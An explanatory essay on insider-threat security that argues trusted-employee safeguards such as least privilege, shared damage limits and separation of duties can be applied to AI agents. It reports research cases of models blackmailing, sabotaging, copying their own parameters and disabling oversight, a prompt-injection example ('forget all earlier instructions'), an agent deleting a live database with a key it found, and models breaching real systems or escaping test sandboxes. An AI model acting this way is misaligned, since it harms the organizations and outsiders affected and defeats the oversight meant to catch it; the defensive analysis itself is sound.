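# Insider-threat security for trusted employees as a precedent for guarding AI systems

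## What insider-threat security is and why it is compared with guarding AI

Insider-threat security protects an organization against harm from employees, contractors and others who hold its keys, passwords or authority. Locks and firewalls do little to stop these people because they are allowed in. A company has to let its accountant in, for example, but it can limit what the accountant has access to, split up sensitive tasks, keep records and have someone else check the work.

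Suppose a cashier has worked at one bank branch for twenty years and nobody there doubts her honesty. The bank still requires a second employee to review and sign every transfer above a certain sum, and neither she nor her colleague takes the rule as an accusation. If she has mistyped the account number, the colleague may notice. If a fraudster has talked her into the transfer over the phone, the colleague may ask the question she didn't think of. The rule also makes it harder for her to pay the money to herself if she has run into debt.

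Some writers on artificial intelligence take arrangements like this one as a precedent for guarding AI systems. These systems now do work that used to require a trusted employee, and their developers have to decide whether to guard against them. If a bank can guard against its cashiers without calling them thieves, perhaps a developer can guard against its own systems without declaring them enemies, even though it can look that way.

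### What counts as an insider threat

The standard definitions of insider threat come from the US government and cover unintentional as well as deliberate harm. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises public bodies and companies on protecting critical infrastructure, describes insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorized access to an organization, or understanding of it, to harm it. This includes harm from "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts". A narrower definition, for CISA's parent department, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The National Insider Threat Task Force, which sets standards for federal agencies, used the same phrase in 2012.

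An insider is someone or something that an organization has given legitimate access to what it values. Insider threat is the possibility that this access leads to harm, on purpose, by mistake or through manipulation by others. By these definitions, even a loyal cashier is an insider and part of the insider threat, because she can move money.

Insiders who cause harm are, roughly, careless, manipulated or malicious. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Carl Windsor, security chief of the network-security company Fortinet, describes most insider data loss as routine negligence, such as sending a sensitive file to the wrong email address or uploading it to a personal cloud account. SecureWorld also gives the example of the acting director of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public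 version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the department.

Manipulated insiders cause the harm themselves, but at the prompting of an outsider who has deceived or coerced them. Security practitioners often list stolen credentials instead of manipulation. The insider-threat subcommittee of INSA, a US intelligence and national-security association, lists them beside malice and mistakes. When credentials are stolen, the outsider logs in as the employee, who may have done nothing. The two cases look much alike to the organization, which in both sees a legitimate account being misused.

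The best-known insiders are malicious ones such as Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence to a hostile state and hid it for decades. Insiders' motives aren't always so clear. Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, had legitimate control of the city's fibre-optic network and then denied the city administrative control over parts of it.

A security team usually can't tell at the time which kind of insider it is dealing with. Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint told SecureWorld that when someone acts under legitimate credentials, it is very hard to work out whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a compromised account. That is a good reason to prefer measures that work whatever the motive. CISA's updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide, published in September 2026, takes this approach. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues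 Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026), one feature of an effective program is access control that limits harm from both deliberate and accidental acts.

Motive still affects how strong a measure has to be. A cashier who is stealing, unlike one who mistypes a number, will choose the colleague who signs without reading. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) call personnel security an arms race because the people it is meant to stop adapt to what the defender does.

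The breadth of the definition also makes the published figures hard to use. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that CISA cites research in which the average annualized cost of insider incidents rose from $16.2 million in 2023 to $17.4 million in 2024, and an incident took 81 days on average to contain. If the researchers counted as widely as the official definition allows, that cost includes misdirected emails as well as thefts. The cost also doesn't show how many employees are dishonest.

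### Models as insiders

A model is a trained AI system. Its developer trains it by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs score well on the training data and tasks. The parameters then stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Because the parameters are stored as a file, an organization can run many copies of the same model at once, each with its own task and context. A copy becomes an AI agent when somebody connects it to tools, such as a browser, a command line or a company's software, so that its outputs carry out actions. For example, a chatbot is an agent if it fills in and submits a bank transfer form, but not if it only explains how to make the transfer.

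Organizations are giving AI agents a lot of legitimate access to things of value. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) report in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that models now run on classified networks of the US Department of War, and that GenAI.mil, the military's generative AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users. Its users can build agents that work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

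The ways in which human insiders go wrong have rough counterparts in AI models. A model can disclose a secret by mistake. Outsiders can also manipulate it. Martin and Mercer give the example of an attacker who slips in an instruction to forget all earlier instructions and hand over the salaries of senior managers. The malicious employee has a less exact counterpart in the misaligned model, which writers on AI define as one whose goals or dispositions differ from those its developer or deployer intended. Such a model need not have a grudge or be greedy, but it could still do what a malicious employee does, including hiding its actions.

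### The objection, and the employee precedent as a reply

People disagree about whether to think about models this way at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, has long urged people who build it to adopt a "security mindset", the habit, borrowed from computer security, of assuming that something intelligent is looking for the flaw. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope answers that machine learning, like most fields, is unlike computer security. He points out that nobody raises children with a security mindset, and childrearing seems to him an important analogue to training a model. A model in training does not face attackers to the same extent as a computer system on the internet, though hostile users may turn up once it is deployed.

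When extended from training to guarding, the objection is that a developer who starts by asking how a model might get around security controls has assumed misalignment that someone should first have demonstrated. The reasoning is that an adversary is someone whose aims conflict with yours, and a trained model has such aims only if it is already misaligned. The objection applies most strongly to guarding models as if they were malicious insiders. It applies much less to guarding them as if they were manipulated insiders, because Pope himself allows for hostile users, and not at all to checking for mistakes.

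Yudkowsky does not put guards first either. Under his proposed design rule, the *Non-Adversarial Principle*, a sufficiently advanced AI should be built so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the system has an off-switch, the designer should first think about how to build a system that wants the switch to exist, not how to post armed guards around it. His disagreement with Pope is therefore less about whether to base a design on conflict than about how seriously to take the chance that the design fails.

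The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* addresses that chance by comparing AI with ordinary software. Ordinary software that is slightly wrong tends to break or do something stupid, whereas a slightly wrong AI system might be powerfully optimizing for some other target, as if a bridge with a design fault looked for ways to collapse and hid them. This is a fair description of what would follow from misalignment. Someone who holds the objection can accept all of it and still dispute that this model is misaligned, because the description does not show that it is, or even that it is likely to be.

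The comparison with employees takes another route. It leaves open whether the model is misaligned and denies that anyone has to settle the matter before putting guards in place. Step by step, the argument, which can be called the employee precedent, is this:

1. Organizations limit, divide, watch and double-check the work of employees whom they believe to be loyal.
2. In doing so they need not presume that any of these employees is hostile. The size of the possible loss, the likelihood of mistakes and manipulation, and the difficulty of knowing anyone's intentions give them reason enough.
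3. A deployed model is in a relevantly similar position. It has legitimate access to things of value, and the people who granted the access cannot be certain what it will do with it.
4. The measures that protect an organization from harm by its employees also protect it, as they stand or after adaptation, from harm by its models.

A developer or deployer has good reason to guard a model with the kind of security measures used for trusted employees, and can do so without showing or assuming that the model is an enemy.

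Few people would contest that organizations guard against loyal staff. Premise 2 is the argument's reply to the objection, but it is less obvious than the bank example suggests, since requiring a second signature might express a slight presumption of dishonesty after all. Premise 3 could fail if uncertainty about a model differs in kind from uncertainty about a person. Banks have employed people for a long time and have some idea of how often cashiers steal.

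If premise 4 were false for every measure, guarding a model would be useless, though it would still not be an insult or beg the question. The premise probably holds for some measures and not for others, because each relies on something different about people. A second signature helps because a colleague checks the work independently, and the threat of dismissal helps because the cashier wants to keep her job. For each measure, we therefore have to ask whether a model has the trait that makes the measure work on people.

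### Who has drawn the parallel

Paul Martin is a former head of the British government's centre for protective security, and Sarah Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. They first made the comparison in January 2025 in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a short commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. They complained that people who protect organizations from insiders and experts on AI were mostly not thinking about each other's subject. The longer paper argues that some of the concepts and methods of personnel security, the branch of security that deals with human insiders, also apply to AI.

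Martin and Mercer start from a different definition than CISA's. For them, a human insider is a person whose conduct breaks an organization's trust and could do harm, and they argue that the definition works for AI if "entity" replaces "person". By this definition, the loyal cashier is not an insider. This matters for the employee precedent because someone who proposes to guard against AI insiders in this sense is talking about systems that have already gone wrong or are about to, which is what the objector complains of. CISA's wording avoids this problem. In practice, much of Martin and Mercer's own analysis avoids it too, because they treat deliberateness as a matter of degree and include unwitting insiders.

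That analysis sorts insiders by how deliberate their acts are, how far an outsider directs them, how well they conceal themselves, when they first became inclined to do harm, and how much access they have. Timing applies fairly well to AI. Most known human insiders turn after joining, and deliberate infiltrators are rarer. Similarly, a model might have a harmful tendency before an organization deploys it, or develop one in use because someone interferes with it or well-meaning developers keep changing its instructions. Intention applies poorly, because it could refer to several rather different things in a language model. Martin and Mercer suggest looking for it in the design, in the instructions, or in behaviour that emerges without either.

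Martin and Mercer offer little evidence of actual AI insiders. Their best case is an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader received an insider tip, traded on it despite having information that the company disapproved, and gave its manager other reasons for the trade. They interpret the result cautiously, noting that management's disapproval had no bearing on how the model pursued its stated goal of making money, and that one can explain the result without any intention to deceive. Another of their cases is a robot in a Shanghai showroom that led twelve other robots away.

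They also acknowledge that many practices in personnel security, their own field, have only a limited basis in evidence, and that the evidence on insider risk, for both humans and AI systems, is "flimsy". This weakens the case that the measures will protect anyone from a model, because there is little good evidence that some of them protect anyone from an employee. It doesn't affect the claim that organizations guard staff without thinking them hostile, which is about attitudes and reasons.

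Pistillo, Stix and their co-authors go further in a June 2026 memorandum to the US government about high-stakes settings such as classified networks. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, released the memorandum. It reduces insider risk to two elements: authorized access, and actions that can damage national security, whether intentional or not. They argue that models now satisfy both, so the risk from a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human personnel pose.

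Those two elements alone would also cover a faulty backup program that deletes files. The memorandum's argument therefore also depends on the claim that models are increasingly able to act autonomously and against the organization's wishes. Pistillo and colleagues support this claim mostly with evidence from research settings, where models have resorted to blackmail, sabotaged tasks, disclosed information without authorization and tried to copy their own parameters to another machine. Some also gained covert access to prohibited tools or tried to disable the oversight on them. Pistillo and colleagues match such behaviours to existing official categories, suggesting that blackmail may amount to a leak and self-copying to theft of government property. They concede that behaviour in controlled adversarial tests may not recur in deployment, but add that occasional variants have already occurred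 there.

"Functionally indistinguishable" is a defensible description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whether a person or a model sent it. But it is much too strong for this evidence as a claim about the size of the risk, and the memorandum is not quite consistent with it. The memorandum also suggests that models may pose a higher risk than people, because most official insider policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel" and so may not cover models. Similar damage does not imply that the same defences will work, either. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adapting the established measures for models, chiefly through adversarial testing, continuous monitoring and controls that hold even if the first two fail.

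The September 2026 revision of CISA's guide, the first since 2020, does not seem to have closed this gap. Infosecurity Magazine describes the new material as covering AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. Security Today reports that it also covers human insiders who might poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose secrets through unapproved AI tools, and outsiders who might deceive staff with deepfakes. In both accounts, AI is a tool or a target, and a person does the harm. SecureWorld says the guide does not cover the insider risk that AI systems themselves create.

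Some practitioners already use the word "insider" more widely. Booth counts a company's AI agents as insiders, along with its contractors and vendors. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, another security company, told SecureWorld that organizations are giving agents broad and often persistent permissions, and that an agent can then expose data or exceed its intended scope without any human intending it. Both men work for firms that sell access controls, so they have a commercial reason to favor the wider definition. But Haber's first recommendation for agents, least privilege, is one of the oldest rules in computer security. It gives each worker or program only the access its task needs.

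## Limiting what each worker can reach

The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists it among eight design principles for computers that many people share. A privilege is permission to do a particular thing, such as reading or changing a file. The principle applies to programs as well as users. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it limits the damage from "an accident or error". They also expect it to make improper uses of a privilege rarer and to leave investigators with fewer programs to check when a question of misuse comes up.

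"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" considers deliberate harm as well as accidents. It says the biggest complication in a shared computer is that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, and it gives the military's need-to-know rule as an example of least privilege. It doesn't count a feature as protection if the feature only prevents mistakes. For example, a message that asks "are you sure?" will stop a slip, but a thief will click yes. Least privilege works in both cases, because a clerk who can't open the payroll file can't leak it by accident or sell it.

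Organizations can limit access for reasons unrelated to employees' honesty. For example, an airline lets its reservation clerks make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names they can supply, while boarding staff can also print the full passenger list for their own flights. The airline may withhold that list from reservation clerks so that the right level of management reviews any police request for it. This restriction doesn't depend on suspecting the clerks. For this measure at least, the second premise of the employee precedent, that organizations can guard against insider threats without presuming staff are hostile, seems to hold.

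### From a list of assets to a set of permissions

To apply the rule, an organization first lists what it has to protect, such as its customer database, payment system and source code. Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) put this step first among the 22 practices in their guide to insider risk, which draws on more than 3,000 incidents that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has collected.

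The organization then defines roles, such as refund clerk or payroll officer, and writes down what access each role needs. It grants access to the role instead of the person, which is called role-based access control. A new refund clerk gets all of the role's access on the first day and loses it when leaving the job, so managers don't have to remember individual permissions.

Workers should start with no access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, the clerk who needs it can't work and complains within the hour. If workers start with full access and the administrator forgets to block something, everything runs normally and nobody may notice for years.

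Permissions should also expire unless a manager renews them, and someone who knows the work should review them periodically. Otherwise, employees accumulate access, which security staff call privilege creep. Martin and Mercer describe how this can happen simply because nobody cancels an employee's old rights after a job change. Someone who has moved from purchasing to accounts to audit may be able to create a supplier, pay it and approve the books, although no one decided that one person should be able to do all three. An insider who already means harm may also collect access on purpose. A review can remove old permissions, but not what employees remember from earlier jobs.

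Administrators are the hardest people to limit because a traditional administrator account can read, change or delete almost anything on a system, often including the records of what the administrator did. Some large organizations have therefore replaced most uses of these accounts with automation. An engineer who needs to restart a server asks a program to do it. Only the program has the necessary power, and it accepts a fixed set of operations that colleagues have approved in advance. Saltzer and Schroeder described the same idea in 1975 as "protected subsystems", programs that alone can touch certain data and that offer everyone else a few defined operations on it. Such a program could report a company's average salary without revealing anyone's pay. Somebody still has to maintain the program, though, and in an emergency the engineer may need an operation nobody thought to include.

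A further rule, which comes from bank security, is that no role should be able to do more damage than the organization can bear. Least privilege limits workers to the access their jobs require, but this rule also considers the most damage they could do with that access, whatever the reason. Some jobs require so much access that misuse could exceed the limit. Narrowing the permissions won't help in those cases, so the job itself has to change.

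Least privilege has less evidence behind it than its age suggests. Gardner and colleagues call their recommendations evidence-based, and their collection consists of cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. These cases can show how insiders used access they shouldn't have had, but not how many incidents a tighter rule prevented, because organizations where the rule worked never enter the collection. The case for least privilege rests mostly on the reasoning that people can't delete what they can't reach. That reasoning depends on the access controls working, and Martin and Mercer warn that such controls are never watertight and that a determined insider can usually find a way round them.

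Least privilege can stop a worker even if she is dishonest and unafraid of losing her job, because it withholds the permissions she would need. It does depend on the organization knowing in advance what her job requires, and on her not easily getting around the restrictions, both of which are reasonable to assume for a refund clerk.

### An AI agent in the role

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is trying to work out how these steps apply when an AI agent does the job. Its first document on the subject, a draft concept paper from February, consists largely of questions. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Harold Booth, Bill Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, how an agent can prove its authority to act, and how to link its actions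 to a human's authorization. They also ask how to establish least privilege when the agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Their proposed project would cover agents inside companies and leave those from untrusted outside sources for later.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference talk announcement, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November 2026 the project's web page at the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, still listed the work as soliciting comments. The page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where SI stands for super intelligence, its new term for AI. A summary of the responses was available by then, but the planned practice guide was still to come.

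NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that Fisher and Galluzzo wrote after the comments came in, is more definite. It argues that an agent should have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it. A credential is what a user or program presents to show that it may act, such as a password or a digital key. Many people now give an agent their own password or run it under their own account. The agent can then do everything its user can do, and the records attribute its actions to the user.

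Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend short-lived credentials. Many digital keys work for whoever holds them, and people leave them in configuration files and logs where others can find them. If a key opens only one service and expires when the task is over, a stolen copy opens only that service and soon stops working. This part of least privilege is easier to apply to agents than to people, because an agent can request a new key automatically at the start of each task, while an employee who had to collect one every ten minutes would get very little done.

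Irreversible actions need a further safeguard, because a single use of a normally appropriate permission can do permanent damage. An organization can let the agent prepare such an action and require someone else to approve it before it takes effect. But NIST warns that people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading, so approval should rarely be required. The organization can also delay the permanent effect. If a deleted database stays recoverable for two days, nobody has to judge the deletion correctly when it happens, as long as someone notices the loss in time.

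### Fifty refunds a day

The damage ceiling needs more care with agents because an organization can run so many copies of one model. Suppose an online shop allows an agent to issue 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each. The most that one copy can cost the shop in a day is

50 × $200 = $10,000.

The shop may well be able to bear that. Now suppose that 300 copies answer customers at the same time, each with its own allowance. The maximum becomes

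300 × $10,000 = $3 million a day,

or $21 million if nobody notices for a week.

A shop with 300 human clerks and the same rule faces the same theoretical maximum, but it can accept that risk because the clerks are very unlikely to all go wrong in the same way on the same day. Copies of a model share their parameters, so a false story that gets an undeserved refund from one copy may well work on the others. A limit per worker relies partly on the assumption that workers fail separately, which is less safe to make about copies of a model.

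The remedy is a shared limit, where the payment system counts the refunds of all the copies against one total. The shop sets that total according to what it can afford to lose. If it is $60,000 a day, the maximum daily loss stays at $60,000 whether 30 copies are running or 3,000. With 300 copies, this averages $200 each per day, or a single full-size refund. The limit can still work because most customers don't want a refund, and copies that get more refund requests can use what the others leave.

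For this to work, the counter has to sit outside the agents and group their identities correctly. Giving every copy a separate identity makes it easier to trace who did what, but if the payment system sets its limit per identity, each new copy raises the total the agents can refund by $10,000. A shared limit also means that one faulty copy could use up the total by ten in the morning and leave the other 299 unable to refund anyone. The shop can reduce this risk by also keeping the $10,000 limit per copy, so that exhausting the total takes at least six faulty copies. It also has to add up refunds per customer, since an agent that can't refund $1,000 at once can still refund $200 five times.

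Money is easier to limit than data because amounts can be added up. A copy that reads one customer's record at a time looks harmless, but 300 copies might read the whole database in an afternoon, and it isn't obvious how much a leaked record would cost the shop. Booth and colleagues raise the related question of how to determine how sensitive data is after an agent has combined it from several sources. A name, a home address and a holiday booking may each be fairly harmless, but a burglar could combine them to work out when a house will be empty.

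### Two failures that needed no ill will

On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. When its credentials didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a key in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The command erased the live database in nine seconds, and the backups on the same volume appeared to go with it. On Saturday morning customers came to collect cars from rental businesses that no longer had records of them.

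Crane had created the key to manage web addresses. He says that he didn't know it carried "blanket authority" over everything else, and that Railway offered no narrower kind. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that keys limited to a single project did exist, but concedes that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that the key could do far more than the job required, which is the fault that matters for least privilege.

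No one had meant to let PocketOS's agent delete live data. Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this sort of gap when they asked whether a certain user, O'Hara, could get at a certain file in any way. Checking whether O'Hara has permission isn't enough, they explain, because he may be able to change the permissions, or to change who can change them. PocketOS could have asked the same question about its agent, which could read a file containing a key that gave access to everything.

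The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the case supports him. But he relies too heavily on what he calls the agent's confession. After he asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. Martin and Mercer caution that a language model's account of its reasoning may not be how it reached its conclusion, though they add that the same is true of people. A wrong guess is a plausible explanation that requires no hostility, but the model's account doesn't prove it.

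Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reported. Railway had already let users undo deletions made on its website for 48 hours, and it has now extended this to commands that programs send directly. The change would have helped a careless engineer just as much. Abdelwahab thinks agents are still different, because people who realize they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, whereas agents tend to carry on. He gives no figures, and his company had an obvious interest in shifting some of the blame to the agent.

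The second failure became public on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players look for hidden items by breaking into computers set up for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), they reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment that an outside company ran. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic did not intend to release.

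Claude had been assigned to break in, so hostile aims of its own aren't needed to explain the incidents. They show how much the tests depended on a barrier that was missing. They also fit Saltzer and Schroeder's point about forgotten prohibitions, since an exercise still works with an open connection and the mistake can go unnoticed. After its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and only then found the incidents, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports six runs with unauthorized access, four of them against the same organization. That is about one run in 23,500. A developer that runs a few hundred tests would probably never see such an event,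 but Anthropic ran enough for three organizations to be breached.

The victims were outsiders who had no say in how Anthropic or its partner set up the test. An organization that sets its maximum acceptable damage based only on what it can bear itself will overlook harm to people like them.

It is hard to say how often agents cause this kind of trouble. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one harmful incident involving an agent. The figure doesn't separate agents that had too much access from agents that did their permitted work badly, and narrower permissions would mainly help with the first group.

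### Where usefulness widens access

Least privilege carries over well to AI agents because it doesn't depend on the worker's intentions or judgment. A worker can't delete a database with a credential that lacks that permission, whether the worker is an honest employee, a confused agent or a misaligned one. In some ways an organization can apply the rule more strictly to agents than to staff. A new copy can start each task with no access, so it doesn't accumulate permissions over the years as an employee can. If the operator discards its context afterwards, it carries nothing it has read into the next task. The operator can also require an agent to request every permission without the risk that it will resign, as a good engineer might.

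Commercial incentives mostly favor giving AI systems broad access. Martin and Mercer observe that organizations deploy these systems because they can process much more data than people, so large-scale access "goes with the territory". People need less access because they can read and do less. No lawyer can read 100,000 contracts in a week, so a firm rarely has a reason to open all of them to one lawyer, but it has an excellent reason to open them to an agent. A company could instead divide the work among many agents with narrow access, but they would miss some of the connections between documents that the company wanted to find.

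Broad instructions have the same effect. If someone tells an agent to find out why sales fell in March, nobody knows beforehand which records it will need. NIST notes that agents working from such instructions can take several unexpected paths to a goal and may use unforeseen tools or data. The easiest way to keep them working is to grant wide access at the start and plan to trim it later, which is how privilege creep begins with people. Granting access only when the agent asks for it is safer, but then someone has to judge the requests. Martin and Mercer imagine an AI insider that persuades a manager to widen its access by claiming that it can't do its job otherwise, which is also what an agent that really needed the access would say.

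Barriers may also be less effective against a capable agent. The July incident at OpenAI, unlike Anthropic's, involved a working barrier. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss comparing the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of a potential attacker, but note that this work is very hard to estimate when it depends on finding an error in the system. Every existing barrier offers less protection against an agent that can search for such errors quickly and with little effort than against human employees, most of whom have neither the skill nor the time.

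The refund agent is therefore close to the easiest kind to limit, because its task is narrow, its losses can be counted, and it needs no technical skill. Agents that maintain a company's software or monitor its security are close to the hardest, because they need access to many systems at once and the skills that make them useful would also help them get around limits. It may be impossible to restrict one such agent's access enough to keep potential losses to a level the organization could tolerate. In that case, the organization has to divide the task.

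## Dividing a task so that no one completes it alone

When a job needs more access than an organization can safely give one worker, the organization can split the task into steps and give them to different people, a practice called separation of duties. Each person can still make mistakes or cheat within their own step, but nobody can complete the whole task alone.

A hotel that buys $18,000 of bed linen might divide the payment among four people. A purchasing clerk checks that the supplier exists and adds it to the payment system, using the bank details from the contract. The housekeeping manager approves the invoice once she has seen the order and counted the linen. The treasurer releases the money. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's statement with the hotel's own books.

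If the purchasing clerk could also approve invoices, he could invent a linen company, enter his own bank account as the company's and approve its bills. Because the housekeeping manager approves invoices, he would need her to confirm that she had received sheets that never arrived. She may also catch an honest mistake, such as an invoice for linen that the supplier delivered to a different hotel.

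The manager approves payments and the treasurer releases them, so the manager can't send money herself and the treasurer can't pay a bill that nobody approved. The treasurer also has a chance to notice that the hotel paid the same invoice last week, or that someone typed $81,000 instead of $18,000.

The accountant's comparison happens too late to stop an improper payment, but it makes one hard to hide. Gardner and colleagues describe an executive director who had access to his organization's bank accounts and accounting system. He wrote checks to himself, recorded familiar suppliers as the payees in the books, altered the bank statements to match, and stapled them to fake invoices. An accountant who got the statements directly from the bank would have seen the director's name on the checks. The comparison also finds mistakes that involve no theft, such as payments that the bank sent twice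 or never sent.

### Rules for who may change what

In a 1987 paper, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this kind of bookkeeping practice into rules for computers. Military computer security was mostly about who could read secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care more about whether their data are correct, and therefore about who can change them and how. Security specialists met that October to discuss the paper, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

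In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change protected data only by running a certified procedure, which somebody has examined to confirm that it always leaves valid data valid. A procedure for paying invoices, for example, has to reduce the bank balance and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. It also has to record the payment in a log that can only be added to, so that nobody can erase the entry later. Separate procedures check whether the data are valid at a given moment, much as an accountant might count the stock.

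The computer keeps a list of permitted combinations, each with three parts:

(user, procedure, data).

The treasurer's entry might be (treasurer, pay invoice, approved invoices and bank balance). It lets her pay an approved invoice but not change the amount by opening the file in another program. A list of only users and the files they may change couldn't enforce this limit, because anyone allowed to change a file could change it in any way.

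The person who certifies a procedure may not run it. Otherwise, a programmer could write a payment procedure that rounds every sum up and sends the difference to his own account, certify it as correct and then run it. Only the certifier can change the list of who may run the procedure, so a treasurer can't give herself new powers.

A fixed list of who may do what is sometimes too rigid. In a small office, two clerks may both need to prepare and release payments, but neither should release a payment she prepared herself. Enforcing this rule, which is an example of dynamic separation of duties, requires the computer to record who did what to each payment. Nash and Poland, two British security consultants, gave a commercial example that was efficient to implement but that the mechanisms in the US government's criteria for secure computers could not enforce alone. They also examined a widely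 used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but met neither the government's criteria nor the Clark-Wilson rules, which shows that an organization can separate duties well without following Clark and Wilson exactly.

### Checkers in banks and software teams

Banks routinely divide transactions between a maker and a checker. The maker enters a transaction, which has no effect until the checker approves it. A bank may require several checkers for a very large transfer, or let one checker approve a batch of small ones.

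Software teams do something similar with mandatory code review. A colleague reads a developer's proposed change to a program before anyone merges it into the official version. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a developer, a reviewer and a tester examine changes independently, and that someone other than the person who changed a computer's configuration validate the change.

Code review is good evidence for the claim, drawn from the employee precedent, that organizations can guard against staff without presuming that they are hostile. Reviewers spend most of their time on bugs, and programmers generally don't take review as an accusation. Separation of duties in general supports the claim less clearly than least privilege does, because Gardner and colleagues justify separating duties mainly as a way to stop one employee from stealing, committing fraud or sabotaging something without help.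 They expect fewer employees to try if doing so requires recruiting a colleague.

Staff can easily get round separation of duties if only a written policy requires it. A developer in a hurry can ignore a policy that requires a review. If the software blocks a change from being merged until a second person approves it, the developer has to get that approval or find a flaw in the software that lets them bypass it.

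### One man in both offices

Barings, a British merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its Singapore futures business, which Nick Leeson ran. Trading firms normally separate the front office, which makes trades, from the back office, which confirms each trade with the exchange, moves the money and records the result. Because futures exchanges collect cash against losing positions, the back office soon learns of losses that a trader might want to hide.

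The official account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). According to the summary of its findings in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), Barings had not separated the front and back offices in Singapore, and Leeson controlled both. He could make a trade and then decide how the books would show it. He hid his losses in account 88888, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*. This was an error account, which firms keep for wrongly booked trades.

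When Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, presented the report to the House of Commons, he said that internal auditors had advised Barings in 1994 to take the back office away from Leeson (Hansard, 1995), but Barings left him in charge of it.

Leeson traded without authorization for more than two years, but most of the losses came in the last two months, and a quarter of them on a single day. The losses stood at £827 million on 27 February and £927 million once the trades were closed out. A separate back office might have found the losses while they were still small enough for Barings to survive, but by the end even a monthly reconciliation would have been too slow.

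The failure to separate the offices was only one cause of the collapse. In a Lords debate three days after Clarke's statement (Hansard, 1995), Lord Eatwell cited the report's list of causes, which starts with Leeson's unauthorized and concealed trading. Eatwell described the second cause as "a total management failure". Better managers might have separated the offices, but they might also have asked why the Singapore business needed so much cash.

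### What fraud investigators find

More ordinary cases come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds by employees, managers and owners that investigators examined between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $104,000, and a typical fraud lasted a year before anyone detected it.

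The investigators attributed 33% of the frauds mainly to a lack of internal controls, meaning rules and checks such as the hotel's. They attributed another 18% to a lack of management review and 19% to someone overriding an existing control. Overrides are a problem for separation of duties, because requiring a second signature offers little protection if a manager can waive it.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed nearly a quarter of all the frauds, compared with about 5% for account reconciliation. Separation of duties may help in a way that the hotel example doesn't show, by putting more people in a position to notice something odd and report it.

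Dividing the payment process between employees does little against corruption, which ACFE found in 45% of cases. If a real linen company bribes the housekeeping manager to accept an inflated price, the sheets arrive, the invoice matches the order and the accountant finds nothing wrong.

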